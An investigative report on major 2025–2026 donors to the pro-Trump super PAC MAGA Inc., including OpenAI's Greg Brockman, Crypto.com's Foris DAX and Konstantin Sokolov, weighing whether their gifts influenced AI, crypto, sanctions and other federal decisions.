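|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes President Biden's main executive order on AI | Before |
| January 21, 2025 | Trump and Altman announce Stargate | Before |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which favors light regulation | Before |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future starts, with a position close to the White House's | Before |
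| September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman give MAGA Inc. $25 million | |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | After |
| December 2025 | The administration withdraws a proposed reporting rule for AI companies | After |
| May 2026 | Trump calls off an order on government access to new AI models | After |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs a weaker version of that order | After |

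The most direct accusation against the Brockmans concerns the reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed on September 11, 2024. It would have required AI companies to report regularly to the government on their most advanced work, which officials said would help prevent dangerous accidents. The news site The Lever presented the rule's withdrawal alongside a list of technology industry donations and described the pattern as "money in, regulations out". Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) repeats The Lever's timeline, in which the Trump administration formally withdrew the rule less than three months after the Brockmans' gift.

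The dates are right, but they omit the most important event. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which the proposed rule was meant to carry out, on his first day back in office, eight months before the Brockmans gave anything. After that, the rule had little chance of taking effect. The Lever's case is stronger if it rests on all the technology donations since 2024, some of which came before Trump took office.

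The executive order on state laws is a better candidate for influence, because it was a new decision and OpenAI wanted something like it. In the order, which he signed on December 11, 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would override them. Executives at OpenAI and other companies had argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation. *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* (Field, 2026) lists OpenAI among the companies that had lobbied against SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models.

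Here too, the administration had shown its direction before September. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. Much of the industry was asking for the same thing, including companies whose leaders gave MAGA Inc. nothing. The gift could have made Trump quicker to act or more willing to listen, but the order would not have been surprising without it.

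The third decision is clearer evidence of the industry's influence than of Brockman's. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary scheme in which AI companies would give the government access to new models up to 90 days before release. Politico reported that Sacks took the industry's objections to Trump the night before the planned signing, and Trump dropped the order. The version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Gizmodo's account names Sacks as the person who intervened and gives Brockman no role.

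### How the state laws have fared

The December order has not removed the main state laws on advanced AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Doing that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.

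New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, seven months after Trump's order, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

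If the Brockmans hoped their donation would free OpenAI from state regulation, it has not done so. Meanwhile, OpenAI no longer asks for this in the same way. In the spring of 2026 the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. After its employees objected, it withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315. It now suggests that the laws in California, New York and Illinois could serve as the model for a federal law, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism".

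Leading the Future made a similar turn. Transformer reports that the super PAC ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for a federal law to override state AI rules. In 2026 it endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions to oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act. Andreessen Horowitz has continued to warn against a patchwork of state laws, so the super PAC's two main funders no longer fully agree on state AI regulation.

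### Protests by users and staff

QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, has made the most visible protest. In June 2026 it said that 700,000 people had pledged to do so, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), a trade site's article that connects the campaign to the gift. (The same article calls Brockman MAGA Inc.'s largest donor of 2025, but Foris DAX gave more.)

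The 700,000 figure is the campaign's own count of pledges. It does not show how many signers had a paid subscription or later canceled, and some may have signed for other reasons. Brockman told Shontell in July that ChatGPT had nearly a billion users, so even if every pledge led to a lost user, the loss would be about 0.07%. The campaign has drawn attention to the gift, but its numbers are not evidence of serious harm to the business.

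Pressure from inside OpenAI had more effect. An employee told Transformer about a tense meeting in May 2026 at which staff pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. The June 1 statement followed. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for employees. Some were pleased, and Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said staff could now show the post to people who work in Congress. About ten days later, Brockman sent his message saying he had no plans to give the super PAC more.

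In July, Stan reports, a group of employees also promised a total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation and competes with Leading the Future. People who listed OpenAI as their employer had given another $220,000 or so directly to Bores and two other congressional candidates, according to Inc. (2026). Together these sums are less than 2% of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. By the end of June, the Guardrails Alliance had raised $741,777.63, while Leading the Future had raised nearly $76 million. The Alliance still claimed some credit for Brockman's reversal, which it attributed to pressure from inside and outside the company.

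That is probably right, since Brockman's own message mentions the distraction to people at OpenAI. But the staff complained mainly about Leading the Future, which was attacking candidates many of them liked. Brockman has expressed no similar regret about MAGA Inc., and he and Anna attended a private dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago in October 2026, according to InternetUA. When reporters asked the White House about the MAGA Inc. donations in January, it referred them to the super PAC.

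### What the evidence suggests about motive

Brockman probably gave the money because he already approved of Trump's AI policy and wanted his company to stay close to the people making it. He has said most of this himself. On New Year's Eve he praised "constructive dialogue", which is a polite term for access, and a large gift to a president's super PAC is a well-known way to keep it. Leading the Future could promote AI in Congress, but it could not earn Trump's personal goodwill, which is the most plausible reason for giving MAGA Inc. an equal amount.

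Brockman's belief in AI and his financial interest in it are very hard to separate. He has worked on the technology for a decade and calls it the most important thing humanity will ever make. He also owns a large stake in a company that gains when the government leaves AI developers alone. Both would lead him to support the same policies, so his support doesn't show which matters more to him. A better test would be a case where OpenAI's interests conflicted with his stated beliefs. His support for a FINRA-like regulator comes closest, but large companies often find a single national regulator easier to deal with than many state ones.

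The evidence that the Brockmans gave the money in exchange for policy is much weaker. Trump's approach to AI was well established by September 2025, and the order that OpenAI had most reason to want has so far failed to stop the state laws. No public record shows Brockman asking for a particular decision in return for the gift. The money may still have affected the timing or wording of a decision, or whose calls officials returned, none of which would appear in a filing. It is also unclear who first suggested MAGA Inc. to the Brockmans, or whether Lehane's general advice on political spending covered that gift.

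## Crypto.com's $20 million

Crypto.com is an exchange where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies. Its American company, Foris DAX, Inc., gave MAGA Inc. $20 million in the second half of 2025, on top of $10 million that February. Crypto.com did not respond when NOTUS asked about its giving. The company was under federal investigation when it first gave, had business before several regulators, and was a partner of Trump Media, whose largest shareholder is Trump.

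### A Texas company with foreign owners

Foris DAX trades under the name Crypto.com. Its *Statement of Organization* (2026) registers a PAC sponsored by "Foris Dax, Inc. d/b/a Crypto.com" ("doing business as"). Singh called Foris DAX the operator of the exchange, while the Brennan Center called it Crypto.com's parent company in February 2026, a term that wrongly suggests it sits at the top of the group.

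The donor, Foris DAX, Inc., very likely has the same foreign owners as the national trust bank that Crypto.com has applied to open. According to a letter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, the bank would belong to Foris Holdings US, Inc., a Delaware corporation whose immediate parent is Foris DAX MT Ltd., a company in Malta. The letter also names Foris Holdings KY Limited, and "KY" is the usual abbreviation for the Cayman Islands. The letter covers only the planned bank's ownership, so the link to Foris DAX, Inc. is an inference from the companies' shared names and business.

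### Why a company may give to MAGA Inc.

Congress banned corporate gifts to federal candidates in 1907, and the ban still stands. But Foris DAX could give MAGA Inc. $20 million because court rulings in 2010 let companies give unlimited sums to groups that spend independently of candidates.

To support candidates directly, a company has to sponsor a traditional PAC, which collects voluntary, limited donations from people such as its executives and shareholders. Foris DAX registered one on February 27, 2026, five weeks after its latest known gift to MAGA Inc. The PAC lets the company support individual members of Congress, but only with small sums.

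Corporate money on this scale is fairly new. During the 2026 campaign, Public Citizen counted $517 million in corporate spending on the midterms, already more than the record $461 million from the 2024 elections. It put the total since *Citizens United* at $1.58 billion. Foris DAX's known gifts to MAGA Inc. equal about 7% of the $517 million.

### The gifts by date

MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report dates the first $10 million to February 14, 2025, less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration. The next $20 million arrived between July 1 and December 22. The committee's January 2026 report lists another $5 million on January 23, about three-quarters of what it raised that month.

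MAGA Inc.'s reports for February and July 2026 show no further gifts from Foris DAX. The company has therefore given at least $35 million, and more if it gave in another month. The $35 million is just under 8% of the $449.4 million that MAGA Inc. raised between the start of 2025 and October 14, 2026, according to PaidForPolitics. In late November, the site still listed Foris DAX first among the committee's donors.

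Crypto.com had made only one earlier political contribution, $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund, according to the Brennan Center. NOTUS found that it also spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in 2025, some of it aimed at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts. It gave MAGA Inc. about 15 times as much that year. Lobbyists can argue for a particular rule, but a gift to a president's super PAC mostly buys goodwill, which the company evidently valued highly.

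### The ban on foreign money

Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving political money, directly or indirectly, including to super PACs. The ban covers companies organized abroad or with their main place of business there, so Foris DAX MT in Malta could not lawfully donate to MAGA Inc.

An American subsidiary of a foreign company may give if it meets two conditions set by the FEC:

- The money has to come from the subsidiary's own earnings in the United States. A foreign parent may not supply it or pay it back later.
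- No foreign national may take part in the decision to give. If a company has foreign directors or executives, they have to leave the choice of recipient and amount to colleagues who are citizens or permanent residents.

A donor to a pro-Trump super PAC has violated the second condition before. In 2018 Wheatland Tube, a steel company, gave $1.75 million to America First Action. Its owner, Barry Zekelman, is Canadian and had taken part in the decision, which made the gifts illegal even though Wheatland Tube was a real American business with plenty of revenue. In 2022 the companies involved agreed to pay the FEC a $975,000 penalty.

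The legality of Foris DAX's gifts therefore depends on whose earnings paid for them and who approved them. MAGA Inc.'s reports list the company's address in Tyler, Texas, but include neither of these details. Foris DAX serves American customers, so it could plausibly have earned $35 million in the United States. It is harder to guess who approved the gifts, because top executives often make the large decisions in an international group.

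No challenge to the gifts on this ground appears to have produced a public result. The Brennan Center's two analyses and NOTUS's study of new donors discuss what Crypto.com stood to gain but do not question its right to give. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint in February 2026 about a different MAGA Inc. donor, Isabela Herrera. The lack of a ruling on Foris DAX is weak evidence that it followed the rules, because the FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes a case, and from May through December 2025 it had too few commissioners to open investigations or impose penalties.

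### Government decisions and business deals

The table lists the gifts in date order alongside the company's dealings with regulators and with Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns the social network Truth Social. Singh's story gives only a period for the $20 million, so events between July 1 and December 22, 2025, could have come before or after it.

| Date | Event | Before or after a gift | Whom it affected |
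|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Crypto.com sues the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Before all gifts | Crypto.com |
| January 2025 | The CFTC under Biden starts reviewing Crypto.com's sports contracts | Before all gifts | Crypto.com, with consequences for rivals |
| **February 14, 2025** | **Foris DAX gives $10 million** | | |
| March 2025 | Trump Media and Crypto.com announce plans for investment funds | After the $10 million | The two companies |
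| March 2025 | The SEC ends its inquiry into Crypto.com | After the $10 million | Crypto.com, though the SEC dropped similar cases |
| May 2025 | The CFTC drops an appeal against Kalshi, a rival | After the $10 million | All prediction markets |
| **July 1 to December 22, 2025** | **Foris DAX gives $20 million** | | |
| August 2025 | Trump Media and Crypto.com announce two deals in Crypto.com's token | After the $10 million, uncertain for the $20 million | The two companies |
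| October 2025 | The two companies announce Truth Predict | After the $10 million, uncertain for the $20 million | The two companies |
| **January 23, 2026** | **Foris DAX gives $5 million** | | |
| Late January 2026 | The CFTC's chairman orders the withdrawal of proposed limits on event contracts | After all known gifts | All prediction markets |
| February 17, 2026 | The CFTC supports Crypto.com in court against Nevada | After all known gifts | Crypto.com's own case, with consequences for rivals |
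| February 23, 2026 | Crypto.com announces conditional approval for a bank | After all known gifts | Crypto.com, though other firms had the same approval |
| November 2026 | Trump Media moves $344 million in bitcoin to Crypto.com | After all known gifts | The two companies |

### How the SEC inquiry ended

The SEC regulates securities, such as stocks and bonds. Under Biden it argued that many crypto tokens were securities too, which would have made the exchanges that sold them subject to its rules. In 2024 its staff warned Crypto.com that they might recommend an enforcement case. That October the company sued to stop the agency from treating the tokens it sold as securities. It withdrew the suit in December, after Trump won the election, and its chief executive, Kris Marszalek, met Trump at Mar-a-Lago the same month.

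Foris DAX made its first gift while the SEC's inquiry was still open, and the SEC ended the inquiry about six weeks later without bringing a case. Of the decisions in the table, this one best fits the critics' account, because it concerned Crypto.com specifically and came so soon after the first gift.

But the SEC was abandoning cases across the crypto industry. Its acting chairman set up a task force to rethink the agency's approach on January 21, 2025, more than three weeks before the gift. In February the SEC agreed to drop its lawsuit against Coinbase, a much larger American exchange, and closed its inquiry into OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. Coinbase had given to Trump's inaugural fund and finances the industry's own super PAC, Fairshake, but MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report lists no gift from it. The SEC therefore did not reserve this treatment for MAGA Inc.'s donors.

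In a staff report that November, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) made the broader accusation that Trump had shielded investors in his family's crypto ventures from federal fraud and securities investigations. They noted that he had been a crypto skeptic until the 2024 campaign, when he began promising deregulation as the industry's money arrived. By their account, crypto money helped change Trump's position before Foris DAX had given MAGA Inc. anything. The company's $10 million would then look more like an attempt to preserve a friendly policy than to obtain a new one.

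### Business with Trump Media

Trump Media and Crypto.com announced their first joint plan, for a set of exchange-traded funds, in the same week of March 2025 that Crypto.com said the SEC had closed its inquiry. Their largest plan came on August 26. According to Fortune (2025), the companies intended to create a business that would buy and hold Cronos, also called CRO, the token that Crypto.com issues. They valued the financing at $6.42 billion:

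$5 billion credit line + $1 billion in CRO + $220 million in warrants + $200 million in cash.

Only about 3% of that was cash. More than three-quarters was a credit line the new business could draw on. The announcement still immediately pushed up the price of CRO by 25%. Marszalek said the project was bigger than the token's entire market value at the time. That suggests why it was so attractive to Crypto.com, since a buyer that large would push up the price of a token the company itself had issued.

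Money changed hands in a smaller deal. The Block's *Trump Media, Crypto.com plan $6.4 billion CRO token treasury* reports that Trump Media agreed to buy about 684 million CRO, then worth $105 million, for $50 million in cash and 2.8 million of its own shares. The seller was Foris Holdings U.S., Inc., which The Block said appeared to be linked to Crypto.com. The OCC's letter confirms the link by naming the same company as the American holding company for Crypto.com's planned bank.

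In that deal, Trump's company paid the donor's group $50 million in cash, more than Foris DAX is known to have given MAGA Inc. Money therefore moved in both directions, though there is no evidence that one payment funded the other. Crypto.com also gained a famous buyer for its token, and Trump Media gained a partner for its move into finance.

In October 2025 the companies announced Truth Predict, a service that would let Truth Social users bet on future events. According to Front Office Sports, users would earn "Truth gems" by using the platform, convert them into CRO tokens, and spend the tokens on event contracts. The service had not launched by April 2026, according to Popular Information's *Trump's CFTC goes to war with states*.

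The companies continued to do business with each other after some of their agreements ended in August 2026. In November, Francis (2026) reported in *TRUMP Crypto* that Trump Media had moved $344 million in bitcoin to Crypto.com, weeks before a deadline on $1 billion of Trump Media's notes. The bitcoin served as collateral, so the transfer was not necessarily a sale.

These ventures raise a more direct conflict of interest than the donations do. Trump may not spend MAGA Inc.'s money on himself, but he profits when Trump Media's shares rise. When asked about his businesses, the White House has repeatedly said that his assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflicts of interest. The trust keeps him out of daily management, but he still benefits from it and knows what it owns.

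The ventures also make the effect of the donations harder to isolate. After August 2025, a regulator who wanted to please Trump would have had reason to help Crypto.com even if the company had never given to MAGA Inc.

### Prediction markets and the Nevada case

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a team winning a game. State gambling regulators say a contract on a game is a sports bet and needs a state license. The companies say it is a financial contract, which under federal law only the CFTC may regulate. A great deal of money depends on the dispute, because a company regulated only by the CFTC can offer sports contracts even in states that ban or restrict sports betting.

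Crypto.com was the first to test the idea. According to *PREDICTION MARKETS*, a review of the industry, it "self-certified" sports contracts in December 2024, meaning it told the CFTC that they complied with the law and then began selling them. Kalshi soon followed. Biden's CFTC began a review in January 2025 but did not reach a decision before Trump took office. That May, the agency dropped its appeal in a case against Kalshi, in effect accepting limits on its power to ban election contracts.

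Nevada's regulators objected to Crypto.com's contracts, and the company sued them in 2025. A federal court denied its request for protection in October, and the company appealed. On February 17, 2026, the CFTC filed a brief supporting the company's position with the federal appeals court for the western states. Popular Information's *Days after $5M donation, Trump administration backs Crypto.com in lawsuit* (2026) pointed out that the brief came 25 days after Foris DAX's $5 million gift.

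The public could not have made that connection on the day of the brief, because MAGA Inc. did not disclose the gift until three days later. It did so on February 20, the regular due date for January's report, though Popular Information described the document as "quietly filed." People in the administration could have known of the gift earlier, but there is no public evidence that anyone at the CFTC did.

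The CFTC's chairman, Trump appointee Michael Selig, gave a different explanation. In a video reported by Crypto In America's *See You in Court*, he said the agency was defending its sole authority over prediction markets and told its challengers, "See you in court." Agencies often fight for their jurisdiction, and the brief fits a policy Selig had already begun. According to the law firm K&L Gates (2026), he had ordered staff to withdraw a 2024 proposal to restrict political and sports contracts and a 2025 staff advisory urging caution about sports contracts. He described the new approach as support for "lawful innovation" under clearer rules.

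All of this also helps Crypto.com's rivals. Chief Investment Officer's *Trump Stands to Make Money From CFTC Campaign Supporting Predictive Markets* lists Kalshi, Robinhood, Coinbase and Polymarket among the companies with prediction markets. Donald Trump Jr. advises Kalshi and Polymarket, so the president's family has ties to Crypto.com's competitors too. If Crypto.com paid $5 million for the brief, its competitors got the same brief for free. A company might still pay if it had enough at stake, but the shared benefit makes a private favor less likely.

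Critics have a stronger case when they object to the whole arrangement, an objection that doesn't depend on Foris DAX's donations to MAGA Inc. Gentry, writing for the Nevada Current after the companies announced Truth Predict, noted that Trump appoints the commissioners who would oversee his own company's venture, and that users could bet on events he controls as president. Common Dreams called the CFTC's policy "brazen self-dealing" and added that Selig had recently recruited industry executives as advisers. They included executives from Kalshi, Polymarket, DraftKings and FanDuel as well as Crypto.com.

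### The bank charter

Crypto.com announced on February 23, 2026, a month after the $5 million gift, that the OCC had conditionally approved its bank. A national charter would let it hold and settle crypto assets for clients under a federal regulator. In its letter, the OCC called the approval preliminary and reserved the right to change or revoke it before the bank opens. The charter does not automatically allow the bank to take deposits or make loans.

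Bloomberg's *Crypto.com Says It Won Conditional Approval for US Bank Charter* (2026) describes the company as one of several crypto firms with such approvals. *Crypto.com Nears US Federal Bank Charter* (2026) lists five that were approved earlier: Fidelity Digital Assets, Circle, Ripple, Paxos and BitGo. The OCC issued the first approvals in December 2025, before the $5 million gift.

BitGo gave MAGA Inc. $1 million in January 2025, but the committee's mid-year report lists nothing from Circle or Fidelity Digital Assets. Circle and Fidelity received their approvals about two months before Crypto.com, the committee's largest donor, so Foris DAX's money evidently did not get Crypto.com approved first.

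## Konstantin Sokolov and the other large donors of 2025

Konstantin Sokolov gave MAGA Inc. $11 million in November 2025, the third-largest sum in the January filing. He was little known in American politics, and he did not respond when NOTUS asked about his giving. Reporters later found that a company he manages had a request pending at the Treasury Department when he made the donation. The other large donors of 2025 include a pipeline company, a future ambassador, Elon Musk, and a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors.

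### A newcomer to political giving

Sokolov is a Russian-born investor who founded IJS Investments, a private equity firm in Chicago. *Konstantin Sokolov, MBA ’05*, a profile from the University of Chicago's Polsky Center, describes the firm's focus as infrastructure, technology and financial services. He previously worked on US government telecommunications systems at Qwest and on acquisitions at the energy company Centrica. He is also a major shareholder in Viva, Armenia's largest telecommunications provider. He gave the university $100 million in 2025, so an $11 million donation was not unusually large for him.

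Before the $11 million, Sokolov's only federal contributions were $3,600 in 2008 to Barack Obama and a PAC supporting him, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Ballroom Donor, a Sanctions Waiver, $201 Million in Public Money* (2026). Since 2025 he has given more than $14 million to Republican causes. MAGA Inc. received $12 million of that, which implies that he gave it another $1 million after the $11 million. The rest included hundreds of thousands of dollars for the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, $100,000 in support of Senator Susan Collins and $120,000 for Senator Pete Ricketts.

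Sokolov therefore gave at least four-fifths of his Republican money to Trump's super PAC. Established Republican donors spread theirs more widely. NOTUS found that the investor Jeffrey Yass gave nearly $54.5 million to federal candidates and committees in 2025, 29% of it to MAGA Inc. Musk gave more than $65 million, about 8% of it to MAGA Inc. Sokolov's giving suggests that he cared more about Trump than about the party, though as a newcomer he may simply have given to the best-known committee.

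Sokolov had already given to another of Trump's projects, the new White House ballroom. The White House named him among 37 ballroom donors on October 23, 2025, as reported in Audacy's *White House donor list for Trump's ballroom includes Chicago entrepreneur*. The White House did not publish the amounts, so the size of his gift is unknown. Trump probably knew about the gift, because Meredith O'Rourke, the finance director of his 2024 campaign, leads the ballroom fundraising and reportedly tells him who has donated, according to the Brennan Center.

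### A copper mine and a sanctions license

Teghut is one of Armenia's largest copper mines. Its main shareholder and creditor used to be VTB, a Russian state bank that the United States sanctioned when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Americans may not do business with VTB without a license from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Dynamic Frontier Holdings, a Texas company that Sokolov manages, obtained one and bought the mine in the summer of 2026. *Trump administration gave firm with ties to ballroom donor the green light* (Kenner, 2026), an article for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, first revealed the license.

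Talking Points Memo then obtained the dates through a public-records request. Dynamic Frontier applied for the license on October 27, 2025, four days after the White House published its list of ballroom donors. OFAC issued it on January 5, 2026. The Brennan Center dates the $11 million to November, which means Sokolov gave it while the application was pending.

Experts told Talking Points Memo that ten weeks was remarkably quick for such a license. But Dynamic Frontier said in a press statement that the Treasury's authorization came on June 1, which would make the wait seven months. The January date is better evidence because it comes from government records. The company may have been referring to a second or amended license.

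A spokesperson for Sokolov told Kenner there was "no evidential basis" for linking his donations to the license. The Treasury did not answer Kenner's questions. The published records do not show who decided the application or whether that person knew about Sokolov's gifts.

The license was also defensible on its merits. Under its stated policy, OFAC may allow a deal with a sanctioned Russian entity when the deal serves both the applicant and the US government. This deal removed VTB, a Russian state bank, from an important Armenian mine, which fits Washington's efforts to gain influence in the region. But it also sent money to VTB, which the Treasury had called a "critical artery" of Russia's financial system. The bank's deputy chairman put the proceeds at 4 billion rubles, or roughly $46.5 million.

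Sokolov's gift to MAGA Inc. was almost a quarter of that price. It would have been an expensive way to get one license, unless he expected the mine to be worth far more than he paid. If he gave for business reasons at all, it is more plausible that he wanted good relations with the administration more broadly. In *Inside Trump Donor Konstantin Sokolov’s Business Ties to Russia*, Lautman and Luchkov (2026) describe his interests in telecommunications, mining, energy and data centers across Europe, Armenia and Central Asia. Many of those businesses could benefit from American diplomatic support.

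### The Caucasus fund

In July 2026, the State Department made Sokolov chairman of the TRIPP+ Enterprise Fund, which has $201 million in US backing to invest in the South Caucasus, a region that includes Armenia. The fund is named after the Trump Route for International Peace and Prosperity, an administration project to develop a transport corridor in the region.

Sokolov's experience as an infrastructure investor in Armenia is a reasonable qualification for the job, but the main objection is that he would be directing public money into a region where he owns businesses. Reuters examined those holdings and the possible conflicts of interest, according to PAN.am's *Reuters raises conflict-of-interest concerns over Trump’s Caucasus fund chief* (2026). Talking Points Memo, citing unnamed sources, also reported that Sokolov had convened meetings about investments related to 1789 Capital, Donald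 Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm.

The appointment came eight months after the $11 million gift, a weaker connection in time than the license had, but it depended more on political judgment. OFAC has a stated test for licenses, while an administration choosing a chairman can pick from many qualified people and may well prefer someone it already knows as a donor.

### Three gifts of $5 million

Stephen Schwarzman, Benjamin Landa and Asha Jadeja each gave $5 million in the second half of 2025. The financial press covered Schwarzman's donation, including Alternative Credit Investor in *Blackstone’s Steve Schwarzman among major donors to Trump’s super PAC* (2026). His firm, Blackstone, invests in so many industries that decisions on taxes, lending, housing and retirement savings all affect it. He therefore has many reasons to want officials to listen to him, but it is hard to connect his gift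 to any particular decision.

Landa built one of New York's largest nursing-home businesses. He donated in August 2025, and Trump nominated him as ambassador to Hungary early in 2026. Presidents of both parties have long made large donors ambassadors, so the nomination is less unusual than the size of the gift. Landa also had a financial interest in health policy, because nursing homes get much of their income from Medicare and Medicaid. He did not respond to NOTUS.

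Jadeja gave the fullest explanation of the three. She told NOTUS that she had been a Democrat for 30 years but was "really spooked" by the Biden administration's immigration policies and its refusal to discuss Biden's health. She also objected to Democrats' opposition to voter ID and praised Trump for closing the border and attracting foreign investment. She gave $33,400 to Hillary Clinton's joint fundraising committee in 2016, which supports her claim that she changed sides.

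She said that donors to MAGA Inc. get no special privileges "except sincere thank you", but added that she liked the committee's polling data. She has also posted photographs of herself with Vice President JD Vance, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Even if she never asks for anything, such access is valuable to a donor who speaks publicly about US-India partnerships.

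MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report lists $100,000 from Jadeja on January 15, 2025, five days before the inauguration, and gives her occupation as "retired". A later gift brought her total to just over $5.1 million, according to India West.

### Smaller gifts in the January filing

Jared Isaacman, the founder of the payments company Shift4, gave $1 million on June 30, 2025, and another $1 million in September. Trump had nominated him to run NASA but withdrew the nomination at the end of May. He nominated Isaacman again in November, and the Senate confirmed him in December. Isaacman made both gifts between the two nominations, and they may have helped restore his standing with Trump. But Trump had first nominated him before either gift, and Isaacman's experience as a private astronaut made him a serious candidate.

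The e-cigarette maker Juul Labs gave $1 million, according to Particle News' *MAGA Inc enters 2026 with nearly 300 million war chest for midterms* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration, which decides which e-cigarettes companies may sell in the United States, authorized Juul's in July 2025. The January filing covers donations from July onward, so the authorization may have come before the gift. Juul would still have had reason to want friendly regulators, since it also needs permission to sell new products.

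Isabela Herrera gave $1 million in July, after giving $2.5 million in December 2024. Between the two donations, the Justice Department dropped the most serious charges against her father, a banker accused of trying to bribe a governor of Puerto Rico, and agreed to a misdemeanor plea. A department spokeswoman said the decision "was not influenced by any donation to MAGA Inc.", The Independent reported. Trump later pardoned her father.

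Follow the Crypto, a site that tracks the cryptocurrency industry's political spending, lists a $1,499,985 gift from the exchange Gemini on October 21, 2025, but Gemini may not have been the donor. When MAGA Inc. receives cryptocurrency, it sells the coins through Gemini Trust Company, records the proceeds under Gemini's name, and names the person who gave the coins in separate entries.

All of Gemini's entries in the mid-year report are of this kind:

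- Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, Gemini's founders, gave bitcoin that sold for about $1 million.
- Eric Schiermeyer of Gala Games gave coins worth about $401,000.
- Chase Zimmerman, the chief executive of Miles Per Hour Inc., gave $1.5 million in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.

Follow the Crypto credits Gemini with $4.4 million in total, including $2.9 million from these people. The October entry is $15 short of $1.5 million, which is about what a sale of dollar-pegged coins would bring after a small fee. That money probably came from another donor too.

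### Who supplied the first $177 million

By June 30, 2025, before Sokolov or the Brockmans had given anything, MAGA Inc. had nearly two-thirds of the money it would hold at year-end. The table groups every source of $2 million or more in the mid-year report. Together, these sources supplied 73% of the committee's receipts for those six months.

| Industry | Sources of $2 million or more | Together | Share of receipts |
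|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Energy Transfer, $12.5 million; Kelcy Warren, $12.5 million | $25.0 million | 14% |
| Political groups | Securing American Greatness, $13.75 million; Make America Great Again Inc., $10.6 million | $24.3 million | 14% |
| Finance | Jeffrey Yass, $16 million; Jeffrey Sprecher and Kelly Loeffler, $5 million; United Wholesale Mortgage, $2 million | $23.0 million | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | Foris DAX, $10 million; Blockchain.com, $5 million; Tools for Humanity, $5 million; Ondo Finance, $2.1 million | $22.1 million | 12% |
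| Health care | United HealthCare Services, $5 million; Extremity Care, $5 million; Frederick Cooper of QOL Medical, $2 million | $12.0 million | 7% |
| Technology | Elon Musk, $5 million; Marc Andreessen, $3 million; Ben Horowitz, $3 million | $11.0 million | 6% |
| Consumer goods | Ronald Lauder (cosmetics), $5 million; RAI Services (tobacco), $2 million; Florida Crystals (sugar), $2 million; Lynsi Snyder-Ellingson of In-N-Out Burger, $2 million | $11.0 million | 6% |

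The cutoff understates the crypto industry's giving because many of its donations were smaller. BitGo, Ava Labs, Exodus, Input Output Global, Marathon Digital and MicroStrategy each gave $1 million. Including similar sums from the investment firm Paradigm, the Winklevoss twins and others, the industry gave at least $32 million, far more than the energy industry.

About $165.4 million of the committee's $176.9 million in receipts came from new donations. The rest was nearly $1 million in bank interest and $10.6 million that the 2024 committee, Make America Great Again Inc., transferred on April 30. The older committee had $6.9 million left in late November 2024, so it must have taken in more after the election.

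### What the first-half donors had at stake

Public Citizen noted that Energy Transfer was suing the federal pipeline safety agency and asking a judge to declare the agency's in-house enforcement system unconstitutional. Like its competitors, the company also stood to gain from Trump's wider support for oil and gas.

Yass's firm, Susquehanna International Group, owns a large stake in ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. Congress had voted to ban the app starting January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. Yass gave MAGA Inc. $1 million on January 17 and $15 million on March 6. William Ford, who runs General Atlantic, another ByteDance investor, gave $1.25 million on January 16. Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing the ban.

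But Trump had turned against the ban before these gifts, arguing during the 2024 campaign that it would help TikTok's rival Meta, according to Sludge's *TikTok Billionaire Donates Millions to Trump as He Repeatedly Delays Ban* (2025). Yass was also a longtime conservative donor who had given more than $50 million to the Club for Growth's super PAC, which backs low taxes and small government, so he would probably have given to Republicans in 2025 even without a stake in TikTok. His access was unusual, though. Sludge cites a Reuters report that he was leading talks with the White House about a bid for the app's American business.

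Extremity Care, which sells skin substitutes for treating wounds, gave $5 million on February 24. In April, the administration postponed new limits on Medicare coverage for such products. The delay helped the whole industry, but a company that depends on one type of product had much more to gain than a diversified firm.

Readers can also easily count the company's gift more than once, because the mid-year report lists the $5 million under Extremity Care, again under the two companies that own it, and a third time under the two men behind those companies. One reposted version of Public Citizen's list added these entries together and reported $15 million.

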